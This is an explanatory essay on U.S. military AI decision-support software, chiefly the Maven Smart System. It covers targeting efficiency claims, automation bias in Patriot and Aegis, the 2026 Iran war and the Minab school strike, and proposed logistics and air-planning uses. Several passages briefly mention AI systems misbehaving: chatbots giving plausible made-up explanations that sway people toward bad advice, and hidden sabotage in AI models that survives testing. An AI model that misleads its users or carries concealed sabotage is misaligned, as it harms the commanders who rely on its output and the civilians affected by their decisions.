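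Support from senior leaders mattered too. Work gave the team money and protection, and Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, so the team could abandon a plan that was not working. Probasco calls O'Callaghan and Cukor "trilingual" because they understood technology, military operations and contracting. She recommends that the Pentagon train and promote more officers like them.

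Turning Maven toward artillery also made enemies, because it took money that intelligence officials had planned to use themselves. Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss, which small startups can rarely afford. In 2024 the corps's version of Maven still had no guaranteed long-term funding.

A single success cannot show which of these conditions were necessary, but it can be roughly compared with Maven's failure in Somalia. That effort had the same director and the same backing from Work, yet the troops unplugged the software. By 2020 the algorithms were better and the developers worked much more closely with users. High-level support alone therefore seems not to have been enough, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of closer cooperation and better technology.

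The corps soon used MSS outside exercises, to find possible targets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and pass their locations to Ukrainian forces. The record was 267 in one day, according to Kraus. In early 2024, U.S. forces in the Middle East used Maven's algorithms to locate rocket launchers in Yemen and narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco claims that the corps used MSS to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a team that handled targets needing a quick strike. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in U.S. military history. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

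Probasco gives no source for either number and does not say whether "performance" means targets per hour, time per target or something else. The comparison probably came from the corps, which gave interviews and shared MSS data with her project under a formal agreement. Later accounts add little. CSIS links the result to the 2023–2024 exercises but quotes Probasco for the numbers. Army Times describes the result as the same workload, while CSET's summary of *Building the Tech Coalition* describes it as equal "artillery firing efficiency", a different measure.

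The two head counts may also cover different groups. Twenty is the number of people in the corps's cell, but the wording about 2003 suggests that many of the two thousand supported the cell from outside. A matching count for the corps would include the people who supplied its satellite images and the company engineers who maintained its software. O'Callaghan has since described a smaller saving from MSS, a tenfold cut in the staff needed to plan something as large as the Iraq War, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which cites The Economist. The two ratios don't contradict each other, because planning a war is a different task from hitting urgent targets, but they show that a hundredfold saving doesn't apply to every task.

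Even with matching counts, the comparison would be between a war and a series of exercises. In an exercise, organizers choose the targets, and nobody dies if the cell picks the wrong one. Communications and weapons also improved between 2003 and 2023, and not all of that improvement was due to Maven. A better test would be to give similar teams the same scenario with and without MSS, then count the targets they found, missed and misidentified.

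MSS plausibly saves a great deal of labor, since so much of the old work was moving data from one place to another. But the size of the saving is unproven, as is the effect of MSS on mistakes.

### Learning at the front

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), published by the Army War College, describes three ways for militaries to adopt AI. Western governments put testing, certification and oversight first, and their programs typically take 5 to 10 years to reach the field. Russia sends weapons to the front early and changes them within weeks when operators report problems. China has a strong commercial AI industry, and the state moves the industry's products quickly into military use. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately because its speed depends on a war for survival, which no peacetime military can reproduce.

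The main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. Russia claims that it hits its target 77.7 percent of the time. Even if the true rate were a quarter of that, each hit would cost less than $200,000, so the cost argument holds even if Russia greatly overstates the rate. The broader claim that Russian and Chinese institutions adapt faster is harder to check. Ruzic acknowledges that the Chinese model is deduced from outside signs, such as exercises and official writings.

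The XVIII Airborne Corps does not fit the Western model well. It ran a new development cycle every 90 days under existing rules, using flexible contracts and embedded engineers, and Ruzic wants the United States to use both more. Its experience supports the view that the obstacle is institutional. But MSS is software, which is much easier to revise every 90 days than a missile or an aircraft.

Ruzic also wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect, the money spent for each result on the battlefield. Like the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, this measure can make a careless unit look efficient unless someone also counts strikes on the wrong target.

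### A new source of uncertainty

CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023) examines what happens when military AI goes wrong. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield, the enemy's intentions and their own ability to survive an attack. But a system that predicts from patterns in data can always fail unexpectedly, so leaders who rely on one face a new uncertainty about when it will fail and what will follow. Making the system more robust against one kind of failure often reduces its performance or makes another kind of failure worse.

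CSET traces three routes from such failures to escalation:

- **Accidental:** One side uses AI in an attack, or interferes with the other side's AI. A system then fails in a way nobody foresaw, and the effects spread.
- **Inadvertent:** Leaders act on bad information from a system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the problem, and so worsen a crisis without meaning to.
- **Deliberate:** A country discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. Its leaders no longer know whether important forces will work or survive, and if war seems close, they may choose to escalate.

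These are scenarios, with no count of how often they happen. RAND's wargame about North Korea is only a partial parallel, because its autonomous defenses worked as the players had set them to, while CSET is concerned with systems that malfunction or mislead.

The argument also does not show that AI leaves leaders more uncertain overall, since human analysts make mistakes too. Commanders can plan around a known error rate, even a high one, but a rate that changes without warning is more dangerous. The soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed when weather affected an algorithm, but they were training against practice targets. In a war, soldiers may take much longer to learn that a detection was wrong, or may never learn it.

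CSET recommends setting requirements for each mission, such as measures of a system's confidence, and involving senior decision-makers in testing. It also advises using AI for narrow questions and leaving judgments such as an enemy's intent to people. But according to CSIS, a former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that large language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

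### Patriot, Aegis and the person in the loop

Leaving the final decision to a person helps only if that person is able and willing to disagree with the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines why people often fail to, and sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels: the user, the design of the system and the organization that uses it.

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla to illustrate the user's role. In 2016, a driver who was watching a movie ignored repeated alerts and died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Drivers often overestimate what such systems can do, so the researchers recommend qualification standards for users. But knowledge may not be enough. Weeks before the crash, Tesla's own president tried Autopilot and admitted missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

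Kahn and colleagues use airliners to illustrate design choices. Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing lets pilots override the automation. Both approaches have good safety records, but both have failed. Boeing added stabilizing software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. On an Air France Airbus in 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane while facing many alerts. Kahn and colleagues don't favor either approach, but they want manufacturers to apply one consistently and explain any departure from it.

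The military comparison concerns the role of the organization, in this case the Army and the Navy. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track incoming missiles and aircraft and can run with similar degrees of automation. Operators can identify a target themselves or let the system do it. They can approve each launch or let the system fire by itself, with a person able to stop it.

The Army favored automation for Patriot, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged confidence in it. In 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly fire incidents in Iraq. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semiautomatic mode, and a human operator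 confirmed the mistaken target without providing a real check.

The Navy relied more on its sailors, several of whom help identify each aircraft even when Aegis could do it alone. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and expected an attack, reported a descending military one. Patriot's operators had trusted their system too much, while the Vincennes crew failed to use correct information from theirs. Calibrated trust is therefore a better goal than either confidence or suspicion.

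The evidence that organizational policy caused these outcomes is stronger for the Army than for the Navy, because the Army's 2002 guidance came before the shootdowns. To show the Navy's skeptical culture, Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident. The manual may partly reflect lessons from the disaster, so it is weak evidence of how the crew had trained.

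*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both shootdowns to flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops their software. It also covers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The two explanations are compatible, and a Defense Science Board review of the 2003 incidents faulted Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy. If poor development contributed, having soldiers and engineers revise software together, as the XVIII Airborne Corps did, should prevent some accidents that operator training alone would not.

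Kahn and colleagues exclude time pressure and workload from their study, but these may be the biggest risks for MSS. Describing to Manson what it was like to approve Maven's detections, one officer said, "Accept. Accept. Accept." Army leaders hope that firing units will use MSS to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

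## AI advice for commanders, before and during the Iran war (2025–2026)

By 2025, companies were offering commanders software for much more than finding targets. They said some products could forecast unrest or combat outcomes. Demonstrations showed chatbots that could identify enemy units, suggest plans and send orders to a drone. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for commanders who must judge such products without knowing how they work. It expands *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper by the same four researchers.

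The guide covers the operational level of war, between single engagements and national strategy, where staffs coordinate units, fires and supplies. Its questions are whether a system's scope is clear, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how well the person and the machine work together. The team surveyed products and research but tested no software, so the guide is a checklist of known weaknesses.

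### Counting shells and reading minds

Two hypothetical requests show how the questions apply. A commander asks how many shells an artillery battery will fire over the next three days, then asks what the enemy commander will do next.

The first request has a clear scope. Its answer is a number that the staff can check three days later, and the guns' rate of fire and the supply of shells limit its size. Probasco and colleagues advise extra scrutiny of any prediction that, unlike a forecast of where a missile will land, doesn't rest on well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data. Even weather, which follows such laws, can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead.

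They compare the second request to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Someone who tosses a fair coin thousands of times will learn that heads comes up half the time, but still can't predict the next toss. An enemy is even harder to predict, because he may change his plan if he suspects that someone has guessed it.

The battery also has better data, since it can count the shells it fires. Its records from peacetime exercises may still mislead, because AI often fails in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston, for example, may do badly in Germany. Data on the enemy commander is scarce, and he may have planted some of it. Few combat models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated.

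An officer reading a chatbot's account of the enemy's intentions has little to check it against, whereas a supply officer can compare yesterday's forecast with yesterday's count and adjust. The chatbot may also give a plausible but made-up reason for its answer, and research cited in the guide found that such explanations can make people more likely to accept bad advice.

Wording can help a little. The 2024 paper suggests replacing "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. A reader can then ask how many cases there were, since the figure could rest on only nine uprisings in ten cases.

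The second problem also affects the ammunition forecast, because a battery fires more when the enemy attacks. The forecast should be fairly reliable for fire missions already planned, but less so further into the future.

### Five safeguards

Probasco and colleagues recommend five safeguards, all of which concern people and organizations:

- Commanders set criteria for when and where a unit may use the system, and withdraw it when conditions change.
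- Operators train and qualify on the system, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal decisions.
- Units go through frequent or continuous certification, using records of how the system performed.
- Each unit has a responsible AI officer, similar to a weapons safety officer, who teaches others and reports problems.
- The military records incidents and harms in a central repository and publishes at least some of the reports.

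The first proposal has a precedent in the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that can fire by itself. Crews switch it to automatic only under strict conditions. The military already qualifies people to use dangerous equipment and investigates mishaps, so the proposals are practical. How much they would reduce errors with AI advice is unknown.

### Twenty thousand users and a war

Use of the Maven Smart System (MSS) was growing much faster than evidence about it. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had 20,000 active users in 2025. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 all combatant commands, the headquarters that run U.S. operations in a region or specialty, had licenses. Neither figure shows what people used MSS for or how well they had trained.

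Pentagon leaders wanted it to spread further. In an AI memorandum on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to catalog their data and give access to it, and told the Pentagon's digital and AI office to enforce the department's data-sharing rules. CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) notes an April DefenseScoop article on the decision to make MSS a formal program of record. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and forces of all the services and allies.) Programs of record usually have their own budget line, which gives them the steadier funding that the XVIII Airborne Corps lacked in 2024.

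The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System (MSS), according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. After a month the total was 13,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that MSS combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. MSS also picked the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed ways to attack.

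The numbers show a high tempo but not how much of it came from MSS. After the first day, the average fell to a little over 400 targets a day. Planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets before the war, so the first day's total is weak evidence of how fast the software can help find new ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco link AI to tempo cautiously, relying on news reports and military statements.

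Tempo is also a poor measure of success, since Iran was still attacking U.S. forces in the region nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, during attacks on a nearby naval base. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at at least 165 civilians. Later reports counted 123 children among the dead.

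The first accounts blamed people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described reviewers working from outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but anyone who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the area was military.

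In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. The review pointed to old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on MSS, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026). O'Connor also cites reports of ignored warnings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, the maker of MSS, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

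The Pentagon has not publicly settled the matter. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that early stages of the military's standard review indicated that the United States was responsible, but that by early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage, in which analysts examine all the intelligence. A separate investigation had begun in March, and members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that Hegseth's advisers were holding the nearly finished report until after the November 3 elections. The Pentagon still had not released it by November 26.

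The competing accounts are closer than they appear in headlines. Software that works as designed can still present a school as a military building if its record is old, and relying on that output without checking it is also a human error. It remains unclear whether MSS replaced a check that would have caught the mistake, or whether the same mistake would have happened without MSS.

If the reported causes are right, the CSET guide identifies the main weaknesses. It includes a question about how often data is updated, but that question is mainly about training data, while the reported failure in Minab was in the intelligence fed into the targeting process. *Beyond Targeting* later listed both kinds of data failure. The guide also warns that organizations may cut people because software seems to do their work. That fits the staffing cuts, although it isn't known whether MSS was the reason.

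Still, this is a weak test, because a checklist this broad would fit many accidents in hindsight and the public doesn't know which of the five safeguards were in place. A stronger test would need the date of the target record, any warnings the software displayed, and how long each reviewer spent on the target. Publishing incident reports, as CSET recommended ten months before the strike, would supply some of that information.

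### From targets to trucks and aircraft

In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at what else such software could do. They define AI decision support systems by six functions:

- ingest many kinds of data and keep a current knowledge base
- generate information suited to each user, such as which units will run out of shells first
- enable users to build their own displays and reports
- automate steps that carry out a decision, such as sending an approved fire order
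- share the knowledge base with other authorized users
- interface with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype data

They then propose two uses. Neither system exists, although the military is developing some of the parts, and all the gains are expectations.

The simpler design would keep Army artillery supplied with ammunition, which runs out sooner when units fire faster. Staff now forecast what each unit will need, collect reports of what it has, write an order and plan the deliveries. They do much of this by email, chat and spreadsheet, and the supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

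MSS already holds the planned targets, which supply much of the forecast. If it also had real-time stock levels, it could keep a draft order ready for a commander to approve. With data on trucks, roads and threats, it could plan the deliveries in minutes. The two researchers compare this to scheduling at UPS and Amazon, but concede that UPS doesn't deliver in contested areas. The Army is working on that problem.

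The other design would support the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. The cycle dates from the Vietnam War and takes 72 hours. Planners choose weapons for each target, then find suitable aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers.

| Stage | Hours before the missions begin | What software could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set objectives | 72–60 | Outside the proposal |
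| Choose and rank targets | 60–36 | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one current list |
| Choose weapons and assign aircraft | 48–18 | Gather the facts for weapon choices, which people still make, and draft the schedule |
| Write the orders | 18–12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refueling times, for people to review |

Carrying out the missions and assessing the results follow, and are also outside the proposal.

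Assigning aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours, according to figures from a 2005 Air Force dissertation. The clearest estimate is that software might cut this to a few hours, including human review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the software would speed up steps that take 60 hours of the 72-hour cycle. That matches the combined length of the three stages, but two of them overlap by 12 hours, so the stages take up only 48 hours of the cycle. The researchers don't estimate how long the new cycle would be.

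The ability to change targets late may matter more than the total number of targets. The target list locks 36 hours before the missions begin, because one late addition can force changes to aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. Software could work through those changes quickly and offer options. One of the researchers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated by the delay during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

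A shared list would also prevent some dangerous mistakes, such as when planners move a building to the no-strike list but someone with an old copy of the target list could still attack it. But it only helps if its entries are right. If the entry for a school is years out of date, every headquarters gets the same error.

The researchers hope for savings like the disputed drop from 2,000 people to 20 in the Army's targeting work, but give no staffing estimate for either design. They list risks including automation bias, weaker critical thinking, less cross-checking, and pressure to use fewer people and less time. Image classifiers can also give wrong answers with high confidence.

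### The pilot's qualifications

For both designs, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think getting the data is harder than writing the software. In their example, a target requires four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two pilots and two available jets that can carry two missiles each. The software can't assign the mission unless it has data showing that both pilots are qualified to use that missile, and that data may be in a file at the squadron.

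The people who keep such files have reason not to share them, since others may misread the data or find mistakes in it. The researchers want these people to help design how the software uses their data, and want top officials to override any remaining resistance.

Orders alone have had mixed success in getting the military services to share data. A Pentagon review called for better sharing about 20 years ago, as did a deputy secretary in 2021. The services now share intelligence and the locations of their units much better, but they have made little progress on sharing data about ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilot qualifications. The January 2026 memorandum makes one office responsible for enforcement, which may help. However, pooling the data would create a more valuable target for hackers, a problem CSET raised in 2021 about allied logistics.

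Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend trying the new tools in command centers during real operations, so that users and engineers can learn from them. Such trials make more sense for ammunition supply than for air strikes. A bad delivery plan can leave guns without shells in battle, but a supply officer can often correct it before the trucks set out. Two further papers are to cover higher command and work with allies.

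### Who chooses the options?

A person still makes the final decision in all these designs. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this is a weaker safeguard than it seems. When software ranks the targets, estimates the harm to civilians and proposes the strikes, it "structure[s] the decision space before the human enters it." Even a careful commander may then be choosing from a list that omits the best option.

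They also point to a gap in the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, which covers weapons that select or attack targets but not software that advises people. They want the directive to name a person accountable for each engagement involving such software and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage.

Human staffs have always shaped their commanders' options too, but an officer can ask a staff member what was left out, and different staffs make different mistakes. Software used by every command can repeat the same mistake everywhere, and it works so fast that officers have little time to question it. Some other dangers in the memo, such as hidden sabotage that survives testing, are based on experiments with AI models, not on known military failures.

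CSET proposes training and certifying users, testing the software continually and designing displays that discourage blind trust. It also proposes using chatbots for narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of orders that allies may see. These measures address overconfidence better than they address options the software leaves out. An operator who knows that MSS makes mistakes can question a doubtful target, but may not notice that a target or a warning is missing.

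Careful review would also use up some of the labor that the software saves. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets once would take 21 people one eight-hour shift. If each check took three hours because analysts had to compare old and new satellite images, it would take 375 people.

Certification could partly address the objection if the exams tested more than operating the software. Examiners could remove the best option from a list, or add a building whose use had changed, and see whether the team noticed.
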